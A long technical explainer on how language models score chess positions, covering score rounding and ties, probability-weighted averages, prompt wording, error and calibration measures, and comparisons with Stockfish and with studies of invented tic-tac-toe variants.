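Stronger models usually give steadier scores, but how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones is a poor predictor of how steady its scores are. GPT-OSS-20B separates them as well as GPT-5-mini does, yet more than twice as many of its scores changed. Model size is not a reliable predictor either, since Qwen3-8B was steadier than Qwen3-32B.

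### What should carry over to board positions

None of these experiments involved a board, but the tendency to give round numbers probably carries over, because it concerns how a model writes numbers and not what they describe. There is slight evidence of it in chess. In three worked examples from Hu and colleagues, all sixteen language-model scores are multiples of 10, while Stockfish's scores for the same boards include −447, +425, −637 and +511. Rounding to the nearest 10 does no harm on a scale that runs to thousands of centipawns, but similar rounding on a scale from 0 to 1 could erase most of the differences between moves.

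The 14.2% figure should not apply to chess. It comes mostly from answers that deserved high marks, where scoring just below the maximum hurts the result. Many chess positions are close to level, so their scores belong in the middle of the range. Engines score a level position as 0, but on a range from 0 to 10, 0 means that the game is lost. A model could confuse the two. A range from −5 to 5 fits the chess convention but requires the model to get the sign right. A prompt could adapt the instruction about perfect answers to define the ends and the middle of the range, for instance 10 for a forced win, 5 for a level position and 0 for a forced loss. Solved positions would provide clear examples of all three.

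How much a shift matters depends on what the score is for. If a range lowers every score in the same way, the best move still scores highest, and a fitted correction can restore the original level. Kim and colleagues found something similar when GPT-5-mini graded answers from eight models. The range from 0.74 to 1.48 lowered the average on Arena-Hard by 9.8 points, but the eight models stayed in the same order on all six ranges. However, each model's average covered 500 answers. A program choosing a move compares single scores, so individual shifts don't cancel out as they can in an average.

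### Thirty moves and eleven scores

If a model scores each of the 30 or so legal moves in a typical position in whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are only eleven possible scores, so ties are unavoidable. Even if the model used the scores as evenly as possible, two or three moves would share each one. A model that favours the upper part of the range might produce something like this invented result:

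| Score | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of moves | 4 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Four moves tie for first place. If one of them is clearly best, a random choice picks it a quarter of the time. If the program takes the first on its list, its play depends on the order in which it generated the moves.

Ties would remain even if the model's judgement were perfect. If it knew the Lichess winning percentage of every position and rounded it to a whole-number score from 0 to 10, every position between 45% and 55% would score 5. By the Lichess formula, that range runs from about −54 to +54 cp. A move that gains 30 cp in a level position, often the difference between a good move and an ordinary one, would usually not change the score.

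Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how common ties are when models grade text. They took 5,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and had twelve models score the answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. Many models gave even the worse answers high marks. The results for two of them, checked against GPT-4's preferences, show what a finer scale can do:

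| Judge | Range | Better answer scored higher | Tie | Worse answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Most of the ties that disappeared became correct choices for Llama, but for InternLM they split almost evenly between right and wrong, as they would with random guessing. A finer scale therefore helps only if the model can already tell the items apart, and fewer ties do not by themselves show better judgement.

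Random sampling also makes the scores vary. Girrbach and colleagues scored each answer ten times at temperature 0.7. The most common score for an answer made up 70–80% of its scores in the most consistent models, but only 40–50% in the least consistent. Because moves are bunched into two or three neighbouring scores, a one-point change can easily reverse their order.

### Averaging over the possible scores

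A program that can read the model's token probabilities can average the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities, instead of using the single number that the software picks:

S = sum of n × p(n) over all permitted scores n

Here p(n) is the probability that the model gives to the score n. In this invented example, 7 is the likeliest score for both moves, so at temperature 0 they tie:

| Score | Probability for move A | Probability for move B |
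|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Weighted average | 7.30 | 6.60 |

For move A the sum is 0.60 + 3.85 + 2.40 + 0.45 = 7.30. For move B it is 0.50 + 1.80 + 3.50 + 0.80 = 6.60. The average breaks the tie in favour of A without a random draw. If some of the probability falls on tokens that are not scores, the program first rescales the rest, as in constrained decoding.

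Girrbach and colleagues tested weighted averages on paired answers, where the judge has to score the better answer higher. The averages matched or beat ordinary scores from 1 to 10, with gains of up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. The researchers broke ties at random, which helped the ordinary scores. A judge that gets 40% of pairs right, 10% wrong and ties on the other half would average 65%. On separate tests against graded ratings from people or GPT-4, weighted averages did about as well as ordinary scores, with correlations near 0.6 for the strongest models. Weighted averages therefore help mainly with separating similar items, which choosing between moves requires.

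The method failed for some models. Qwen3 14B had poorly calibrated probabilities, and Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, did not follow the prompt. There are also practical limits:

- Some providers do not reveal token probabilities. The program can instead request several scores at a temperature of 1 and average them, at a higher cost.
- A score such as 10 or −3 may take more than one token, which a range from 0 to 9 avoids.
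- If the model reasons first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write, and a different attempt could give a different average.

An average can also be a score to which the model gives little probability. If a sacrifice either wins or loses and the model gives equal probability to 9 and 2, the average is 5.5. That is a reasonable expected score for a risky move, but as an estimate of the position's exact value it is 3.5 points off whether the sacrifice wins or loses.

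### What the prompt asks for

Researchers who ask language models to score chess positions word the request very differently. A recent example is *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), which applies one prompt to several GPT and Gemini models:

| Study | Requested score | When the score comes | Forced mates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Centipawns, typically −10,000 to +10,000 | At the start of the reply, with no written working | About ±30,000 |
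| *ChessQA* | One of five centipawn values | After step-by-step reasoning | Left out of the test |
| *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* | Pawns, with 0.00 for equality | After an analysis, a main line and up to four promising moves | The number of moves to mate can replace the score |

Any of these choices could change the score. ChessQA treats the spacing of the options as a way to control difficulty and suggests replacing steps of 200 cp with steps of 100 cp. Hu and colleagues' example of 30,000 for a mate may pull answers toward that number. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores above 10,000 in magnitude for 578 of 2,376 positions in which Stockfish had found no mate, while GPT-5.1 did so for 10 of 2,822. Both models saw the same example, so its effect, if any, depends on the model.

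A search found no 2026 experiments that vary the wording of a position-scoring prompt while holding the model and positions fixed. Hu and colleagues varied whether the prompt described the board in FEN or in words, but they did not vary the request itself.

The closest evidence from chess is about playing, not scoring. Kolasani and colleagues changed what two models saw during games against an opponent that moved at random. The percentages count a draw as half a win:

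| Setting | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests the board and the legal moves | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Same, but with the board in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| FEN, with no list of legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Board and legal moves already in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Previous moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |

Each figure comes from 30 games, so a result of 73.3% could be off by about 16 points either way, and most of the smaller differences may be chance. The large differences still show that presentation matters and that its effect varies by model. FEN helped o4-mini a great deal but Grok 3 Mini hardly at all. The results also include games lost through invalid instructions, so they can't show how much the models' judgement of positions changed. Blunders are a closer measure of that judgement, and o4-mini made far fewer of them when the prompt included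 the previous moves, although its overall result barely improved.

When a model grades text, even translating its instructions can change the scores. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini its grading instructions in Korean instead of English, the share of Arena-Hard scores that changed between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scoring ranges rose from 28.8% to 53.8%.

Another option is to ask the model who is winning instead of asking for a number. The answer alone doesn't show how large the advantage is, but the probability of the answer "White" could serve as a score. Girrbach and colleagues tried a similar method for text, asking whether an answer was good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. This did at least as well as scores from 1 to 10 at picking the better of two answers, but it matched graded ratings much less closely because most of the probabilities were near 0 or 1. If the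 same is true for board positions, the question would be more useful for choosing between two moves than for measuring an advantage.

Showing the model two moves side by side is another way to avoid ties. Girrbach and colleagues note that comparing answers directly can reveal differences that separate scores miss. But models can favour an answer because of its place in the list, and their preferences can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Li and colleagues cite work by Feng and others in which leading models failed to keep their preferences consistent in about a quarter of difficult cases. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Thirty moves need 30 scores but form 435 pairs, or 870 comparisons if the model sees each pair in both orders.

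## How close the scores come to the true value

A score can be readable by a program and fall within a range that suits the game but still be far from the true value. The size of the error depends partly on the measure, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three measures and four positions

Three measures cover most of what researchers report:

- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the score and the reference value, whichever is higher.
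- Rank correlation compares only the order of the positions. Spearman's version replaces each value with its rank and computes 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)), where d is the gap between a position's two ranks and n is the number of positions. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.
- Bucket accuracy is the share of positions whose score falls in the same band as the reference value.

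In this invented example, the buckets are −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 cp, and each number goes to the nearest one:

| Position | Reference value | Judge A | Judge B | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +150 | +95 | 0 |
| 2 | +50 | +290 | +75 | 0 |
| 3 | +80 | +420 | +55 | 0 |
| 4 | +110 | +560 | +35 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 290 cp | 50 cp | 65 cp |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | −1 | undefined |
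| Bucket accuracy | | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Judge A has by far the largest error, and its scores never fall in the right bucket, yet it ranks every position correctly. Dividing its scores by five would remove nearly all of its error. Judge B does much better on two of the three measures, but a program using it to choose among these positions would pick the worst one.

Each measure also has a weakness. Bucket accuracy counts a 10 cp error that crosses a boundary, such as a score of +105 when the true value is +95, the same as an 800 cp error. Mean absolute error is sensitive to a few extreme scores. A single score of 30,000 for a level position adds 60 cp to the average over 500 positions.

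### Why an error needs a baseline

The judge in the last column of the example uses no chess knowledge and always answers 0, yet it comes within 15 cp of Judge B. Its mean error equals the average size of the reference values. That might be 30 cp on a set of quiet openings, but it is 240 cp on a set with equal numbers of positions at −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 cp. A model with a mean error of 200 cp would do much worse than always answering 0 on the openings and slightly better on the other set. Counting the pieces, as in Shannon's formula, is a harder baseline to beat and also needs no language model.

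### Six models against Stockfish

Hu and colleagues compared their six models' scores with those of Stockfish 16.1 at depth 10. They used the original, untransformed positions from four of their test sets and both positions from the pairs one move apart. The table gives mean absolute errors in centipawns:

| Model | Early real games | Random play (colour-swap set) | Random play (mirror set) | One move apart | Random play, pawns removed | Mean |
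|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 114 | 340 | 337 | 408 | 453 | 330 |
| GPT-5.1 | 112 | 340 | 359 | 380 | 620 | 362 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 130 | 361 | 396 | 397 | 686 | 394 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 189 | 384 | 449 | 464 | 729 | 443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 624 | 653 | 530 | 970 | 595 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 533 | 609 | 559 | 636 | 1,340 | 736 |

On average, even the best model was off by more than the value of a bishop or knight. The errors were much smaller in the early positions, which come from rated Lichess games after 8 to 20 half-moves. But the two sides are often nearly level at that stage, so always answering 0 would also do well. Hu and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it is hard to say how much chess judgement an error of 112 cp represents. They also don't report rank correlations, so a model with a 400 cp error could resemble either Judge A or Judge B.

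One of their other sets does allow a comparison with always answering 0. In the 500 positions with only one legal move, Stockfish's largest evaluation at depth 12 was 1,276 cp in magnitude, so always answering 0 would give a mean error of at most 1,276 cp. Grok 4.1 Fast's mean error was higher, at 1,423 cp, even with its mate-level scores excluded.

Positions from random play are harder to evaluate, partly because random moves leave queens and rooks where the opponent can take them. This makes the true values larger, so an error of the same proportion is larger in centipawns. With so many captures available, a count of the pieces can also be badly wrong. This happens in real games too. In the first position of the real-game set, Black's queen stands on d1 and White has no queen, so a count puts Black nine pawns ahead, but it is White's move and a rook can take the queen, leaving the material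 level.

Unfamiliar positions may also be harder for the models to score. A post on Lichess, *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, describes a 2026 study by Pleiss and others in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 chose moves in common opening positions, in similar positions after ten random moves, and on boards with randomly placed pieces. Without reasoning, the models' legal moves in the two unfamiliar groups were no better than random ones. With moderate reasoning, their moves on the randomly filled boards still lost 299 cp on average. Because the study compared the models' moves with random ones, larger swings in material are unlikely to fully explain the results. However, the study tested choosing moves rather than scoring positions, and the table above does not separate unfamiliar positions from lopsided ones.

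The means also leave out every null answer, failed call and mate-level score. GPT-5.1's mean for early real games covers 499 of the 500 positions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's mean for pawnless positions covers only 286. A model's mean error is therefore lower if it returns null answers or mate-level scores for the positions it would otherwise score least accurately.

### Claims of forced mate

A score above 10,000 cp in magnitude amounts to a claim that one side can force mate. Stockfish had found no mate in any of the positions counted here:

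| Model | Mate-level scores, sets from random play | Share | Mate-level scores, forced-move set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 2,822 | 0.4% | 2 of 497 | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37 of 2,131 | 1.7% | 29 of 470 | 6.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 91 of 2,360 | 3.9% | 53 of 449 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 334 of 2,728 | 12.2% | 113 of 494 | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 422 of 2,695 | 15.7% | 162 of 495 | 32.7% |
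| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 578 of 2,376 | 24.3% | 297 of 437 | 68.0% |

The totals are numerical answers, and the sets from random play include the transformed copies of the positions.

Excluding mate-level scores lowers some models' average error far more than others'. For the sets from random play, Hu and colleagues kept only positions that Stockfish scored within 4,000 cp of zero, so a mate-level score there is off by roughly 6,000 cp or more. If counted at face value, these scores alone would contribute more than 1,400 cp to Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error on those sets, and at least about 20 cp to GPT-5.1's. Counting them would probably also eliminate Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead of 32 cp over GPT-5.1.

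Taking the scores at face value is also harsh, because it treats a false claim of mate as a large error even when the side is already winning easily. By the Lichess formula, a side that is 1,500 cp ahead has a winning percentage of 99.6, so a false claim of mate overstates its chances by less than half a percentage point. The same claim at +100 cp overstates them by 41 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat made most of their false mate claims in the pawnless set, where many may have exaggerated a real advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash also made them often in ordinary random-play positions.

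Some of the claims of mate may have been right, because Stockfish at depth 12 can miss a mate. In one position, White's queen gives check and Black's only legal move is to move the king forward. White then has no useful check, and Black threatens mate in three ways. Stockfish scored the position −637 cp at depth 12 but found mate in eight for Black at depth 18.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat | −30,000 |
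| Grok 4.1 Fast | −1,560 |
| GPT-5.1, Kimi K2 Turbo | −900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 |

Against the shallow search, −900 is the closest answer and the two scores of −30,000 wrongly indicate a forced mate. Against the deeper search, those two scores are correct. This is weak evidence that either model had calculated the mate, since two thirds of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers on this set were mate scores. Search depth also matters for the ordinary scores. When the researchers analysed the set again at depth 18, about a tenth of the answers below 10,000 cp were for positions with a forced mate.

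### Choosing among five evaluations

The Position Judgment part of *ChessQA* avoids extreme scores by offering only five answers, from −400 to +400 cp in steps of 200. Wen, Tang and Anderson built it from Lichess's public database of Stockfish evaluations. They took the deepest evaluation available for each position, skipped forced mates and duplicates, and collected 100 positions within 50 cp of each answer, so a position at +100 cp, halfway between two answers, never appears. Only an exact match counts as correct.

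The five answers are equally common, so guessing at random or always answering 0 gets 20%. GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort got 40%. It was the best of the benchmark's 23 runs overall and correctly answered 97% of the questions about rules and piece locations.

A more informative baseline is a judge that always knows whether White is ahead, behind or level but can't tell a 200 cp advantage from a 400 cp one. It would get all the level positions right and, by guessing, half of the others, or 60% overall. GPT-5 scored well below that, so at least some of its mistakes were about which side was ahead or whether the position was level. The accuracy figure doesn't show how often it chose a neighbouring option or the wrong side.

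Reasoning helped on the benchmark as a whole, which has 3,500 questions in five categories:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.6% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.7% | 51.8% |

Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.7 percentage points across the six models that Wen and colleagues tested both with and without it. GPT-5 gained 35 points overall, but at most 20 on Position Judgment if it did no worse than chance there without reasoning. It used an average of 14,823 tokens on each Position Judgment question, nearly twice the limit that Hu and colleagues set.

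ChessQA gives better evidence about reasoning than Hu and colleagues do, because it compares each model with itself at different reasoning settings. In their results, the only reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came fifth of six, but it differs from the other five in many ways besides reasoning.

A search found no Position Judgment results for models released in 2026. Current models may score higher than GPT-5's 40%, because chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* now places GPT-5 at medium effort only 45th for playing strength.

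### Verdicts on moves from 2026 models

The closest evidence from newer models comes from judgements in words. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, gave six models a position and a move and asked each to explain the move as a chess instructor would. They checked whether the commentary treated the move as good or bad. The researchers left out borderline cases, and an engine had labelled 224 of the 265 moves as sound and 41 as mistakes or blunders.

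A commentator that never criticised a move would be right 84.5% of the time, so the researchers used the F1 score instead:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Here a hit is a bad move that the commentary criticises. Commentary that praised every move would have an F1 of 0, while commentary that criticised every move would catch all 41 bad moves but raise 224 false alarms, for an F1 of 82 / 306, or 26.8%.

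The table also shows how often the models made false statements about the position. The researchers split each commentary into small claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop on b4", and had GPT-5.4 check them using chess software. Human players who reviewed a sample of the statements marked as false agreed with GPT-5.4 in 83–94% of cases.

| Model, without chess tools | False claims | F1 for bad moves |
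|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 25.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | 27.6% |
| Criticise every move | – | 26.8% |

None of the four strongest models beat the commentator that criticises every move. This may be partly because asking a model to explain a move leads it to look for something good in the move. Asking directly for a score could give better results. GPT-5.4's F1 rose to 97.6% when it had access to Stockfish, which shows that it could report the engine's evaluation but not that its own judgement had improved.

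### Misreading the board or misjudging it

A model can give a wrong score because it misreads the position or because it reads the position correctly but evaluates it badly. A clearer description of the pieces would help only with misreading.

The plainest evidence of misreading comes from the rotated boards in Hu and colleagues' study. The six models declined to score 1,367 of these legal positions, and in 818 cases they said that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, reported white kings on both d1 and e1. The models gave only 355 null answers for the same positions before rotation, so they misread unusual arrangements much more often than familiar ones.

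For ordinary positions, misreading the notation seems to explain less. Hu and colleagues also described the early real-game positions in words, listing the square of every piece, and compared each model's two scores:

| Model | Average error with FEN | Average gap between FEN and words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 112 cp | 48 cp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 114 cp | 62 cp |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 130 cp | 36 cp |
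| DeepSeek Chat | 189 cp | 121 cp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 cp | 261 cp |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 533 cp | 476 cp |

If GPT-5.1's score moves by only 48 cp on average, switching to words can reduce its average error by at most about 48 cp, which would leave more than half of the error. Kimi K2 Turbo's scores depend even less on the format. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, the gap is large enough that the format could account for most of the error, although some of the gap may be variation between calls.

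In *ChessQA*, adding a list of the pieces to the prompt also raised accuracy on the whole benchmark, from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Up to three points of each gain could come from copying, because one of the 50 tasks asks for exactly such a list.

Stronger models are much better at identifying what is on the board than at evaluating the position. The gap is clearest in GPT-5, which scored 97% on rules and piece locations but 40% on evaluation. Hebbar and colleagues report similar results. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest false claims of the six models but still scored below the commentator that criticises every move, while Qwen3-32B made more than four times as many false claims and had the highest F1.

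A model can also read the starting position correctly but lose track of it while calculating. Hebbar and colleagues found that the open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided such mistakes about the current board, but their lines of play became inconsistent after several moves. Training doesn't necessarily fix this. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) found that training a model to write chess commentary substantially reduced its errors about the current board and its false claims about threats, but the model still had trouble following longer sequences of moves.

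Weaker models can have all of these problems at once. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) tested reading by asking models for the FEN after one to five moves, and separately tested judgement by asking them which of two candidate moves was better. All the models did poorly on both tests.

It is rarely possible to tell from a single wrong score why the model made the error. In the forced-move position above, White has a queen, a rook and two pawns against a queen, a rook and three pawns. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0 is close to what a correct count of the pieces would give, so the model may have read the board correctly and missed the mating attack. It may also have misread the board and arrived at 0 by chance. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking the model to list the pieces before scoring each position, then comparing its scoring errors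 on boards it listed correctly with those on boards it did not.

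## Whether a score can be read as a chance of winning

A score of 0.7 on a range from 0 to 1 can be read as a 70% chance that White will win only if White wins about 70% of the games played from positions with that score. A model's average error against an engine and its rank correlation can't show whether this is true, because neither measure uses the results of games.

### What calibration means

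An evaluator is calibrated if its scores match how often the outcome occurs. For a game without draws, the definition is

P(White wins | score = s) = s, for every score s

The left side is White's share of wins among all positions with the score s. Chess needs a version that allows for draws. If R is the result for White, counted as 1, 0.5 or 0, a calibrated evaluator satisfies

E[R | score = s] = s, for every score s

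where E stands for the average. The score is then an expected score and not strictly a chance of winning. A hundred positions scored 0.5 fit this definition if all hundred games end in draws, and they fit it equally well if White wins fifty and loses fifty. A stricter definition asks for separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, each of which has to match its own frequency. Leela Chess Zero's newer networks produce all three, whereas Hu and colleagues asked language models for only one.

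A score can match players' chance of winning and still be inaccurate as an estimate of the position's exact value. Suppose White can force a win from a position, but club players with White win only 80% of their games from it. A score of 0.8 is the correct chance of winning for club players, but it is 0.2 below the exact value of 1.

Discrimination, which is how well an evaluator separates better positions from worse ones, is also distinct from calibration. If White scores 50% overall, an evaluator that gives every position 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing a move. An evaluator can also rank all positions perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it halves every correct probability.

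### Reliability diagrams and the Brier score

A reliability diagram shows calibration as a graph. The researcher sorts the positions by score, divides them into groups, and plots each group's average result against its average score. A calibrated evaluator's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean that White does worse than the scores suggest. Making the groups equal in size prevents a point from being based on only a few positions. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a study of language models that compare written answers, uses ten equal-sized groups for each model.

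Even so, small groups give noisy estimates. If White's true chance is 50%, the observed share of wins in 25 games has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The error falls to 5 points with 100 games and to 1 point with 2,500. These have to be separate games, because positions from the same game share its result. In Park's data, games that reached at least one of the balanced positions reached 1.8 of them on average.

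The Brier score is the average of (score − result)², so lower is better and 0 is perfect. In an invented example, an evaluator scores 100 positions from a game without draws. It gives fifty of them 0.9, and White wins 70% of those games. It gives the other fifty 0.6, and White wins 30%.

- Each win in the higher group adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each loss adds 0.81, for an average of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.
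- In the lower group the average is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30.

The Brier score is the mean of the two, 0.275. Answering 0.5 for every position gives 0.25, so the evaluator does worse than a constant guess, even though it puts the two groups in the right order.

A standard decomposition shows what went wrong:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's score and its share of wins, here (0.2² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.065. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of wins and the overall share, here 0.2² = 0.04. Resolution measures how far the evaluator separates better positions from worse ones, so it lowers the total. Uncertainty is the variance of the results, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no evaluator can change it. The total is 0.065 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.275.

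The table compares other scores for the same two groups of positions. Discrimination is again the chance of a correct ranking, here of a random won position above a random lost one.

| Scores for the two groups | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.065 | 0.04 | 0.275 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
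| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Recalibration, which replaces 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.3, removes all the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.21. Discrimination stays at 0.70 because the positions remain in the same order. The last row has the same resolution as the first because resolution depends only on how the scores group the positions, not on which group scores higher.

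The same formula works for expected scores, but draws reduce the uncertainty. If 60% of games end in draws and each side wins 20%, always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.10. In the engine games behind NCM's report, 98.7% of games from positions scored 0 with a typical amount of material ended in draws. Always answering 0.5 on those positions would give a Brier score of about 0.003. A Brier score therefore means little without the score that a constant answer gets on the same positions.

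### Whose games count as the outcome

A reliability diagram compares a model's scores with game results, so whether the model appears calibrated can depend on which games are used. By the conversions described earlier, players rated 2300 on Lichess score about 0.59 from +100 cp, while Stockfish scores about 0.75 against itself. A model that answered 0.59 for all such positions would be calibrated for the human games but about 0.16 too low for the engine games.

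Under perfect play the only results are 1, 0.5 and 0, so a score of 0.59 can't be the true value of any single position. It can still be calibrated across many positions. If 18% of the positions with that score are wins for White and 82% are draws, their average value is 0.59. The score reflects the evaluator's uncertainty about which positions are won. For club players, it also reflects the chance that a player fails to win a won position.

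Even within a named group of players, the same score can correspond to different chances of winning. According to Stockfish's documentation, those chances depend on the opponent and the time control, and a side with a negative evaluation can still beat a weak opponent. Park therefore predicted results from the gap between the players' ratings, their level and the speed of the game, instead of using a ready-made curve. Between equally rated players, White scored 0.515 in blitz, 0.510 in rapid and 0.505 in classical games. Those differences are small, but a gap of a few hundred rating points often matters far more than a pawn. A prompt that asks for "White's probability of winning" usually includes no information about the players.

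Scores can also be right on average for a group of positions but wrong for each position. A model that scored all of Park's balanced positions at their average result would pass a calibration test on them, but it would miss the advantage one side has in each position.

### Payoffs for 121 invented games

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of language models that estimate chances in board games. It covers 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, most of them new and so unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The variants differ in board size, the number of pieces in a row needed to win, and the rules for each player. In one, for example, the board is five-by-five, and the first player needs three in a row while the second needs only two.

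Told to assume that both sides would "play reasonably", the models read the rules and answered two questions with numbers from 0 to 100:

- In games that produce a winner, how often is it the first player?
- How often do the players draw?

The researchers combined the answers, written here as fractions q and d, into a payoff for the first player between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win:

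payoff = (1 − d) × (2q − 1)

With q = 0.7 and d = 0.4, the first player wins 42% of games and loses 18%, so the payoff is 0.24. The expected score is (payoff + 1)/2, or 0.62.

Asking for the chance of a draw separately from the first player's chance of winning a decisive game keeps draws separate, but a model may give the overall chance of winning instead. For a game in which nine in a row wins on a ten-by-ten board, DeepSeek R1 put the first player's chance at 10% and the chance of a draw at 90%. The 10% makes sense as an overall chance, with the first player winning every game that isn't drawn and a payoff of +0.10. But the question was about decisive games only, so the formula takes the second player to win 90% of them, and the payoff is −0.08. When a draw is certain, the question about decisive games has no answer. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025),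 the companion study of human judgements, uses 50% in such cases, which is roughly what people answered.

Collins and colleagues sampled every model 20 times per game, at a temperature of 1.0 for o1, o3 and GPT-5 and 0.7 for the others, and averaged the payoffs. About 20 people also judged each game without having played it. The researchers were able to estimate the payoff under optimal play for 78 games. They calculated it where possible. For the other games, they had a search program play against itself 50 times and accepted the result if it was the same every time. The 43 games without an estimate are probably harder to judge on average.

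In the table, R² measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between the payoffs and the optimal payoffs, and deviation is the average distance between the two on the scale from −1 to +1.

| Evaluator | R² | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, direct answer | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3, direct answer | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, written reasoning | 0.30 | 0.48 |
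| GPT-4, written reasoning | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3, written reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| o1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| o3 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| People | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Simulated games between random players | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Converted to an expected score, GPT-5's deviation is 7.5 percentage points, compared with 21 to 26 for the direct answers. None of the direct answers had a higher R² than estimates from simulated games in which both players move at random. Asking GPT-4 to reason in writing didn't change its deviation, and the larger gains came with models trained to reason.

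Those models often reasoned without playing the games out. Collins and colleagues used o3 to classify the reasoning available to them, and it found simulated moves in 15% of DeepSeek R1's attempts and 44% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Both models compared the games with familiar ones in more than three quarters of attempts.

### Why better answers matched people less well

From GPT-4 to o1 and o3, OpenAI's models came closer both to optimal play and to the human judgements. GPT-5 moved closer still to optimal play but matched people less well than o3 did. Results for individual games suggest why. The first player can force a win in all four games below, so the optimal payoff is +1:

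| Game | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, medium | GPT-5, high | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5, three in a row, first player may win only diagonally | −0.63 | −0.21 | +1.00 | +0.12 |
| 4×4, three in a row, first player may not win diagonally | −0.26 | +0.69 | +1.00 | −0.08 |
| 3×3, three in a row, first player opens with two pieces | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.54 |
| 10×10, two in a row | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.91 |

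In the first game, the first player can force a win despite a restriction that looks like a serious handicap. The first player takes the centre, and the reply can block only one of the two long diagonals. A second piece next to the centre on the other diagonal then leaves an empty square at each end, and the second player can't fill both. GPT-5 rated the first player's chances as poor at low effort but gave the correct answer at high effort.

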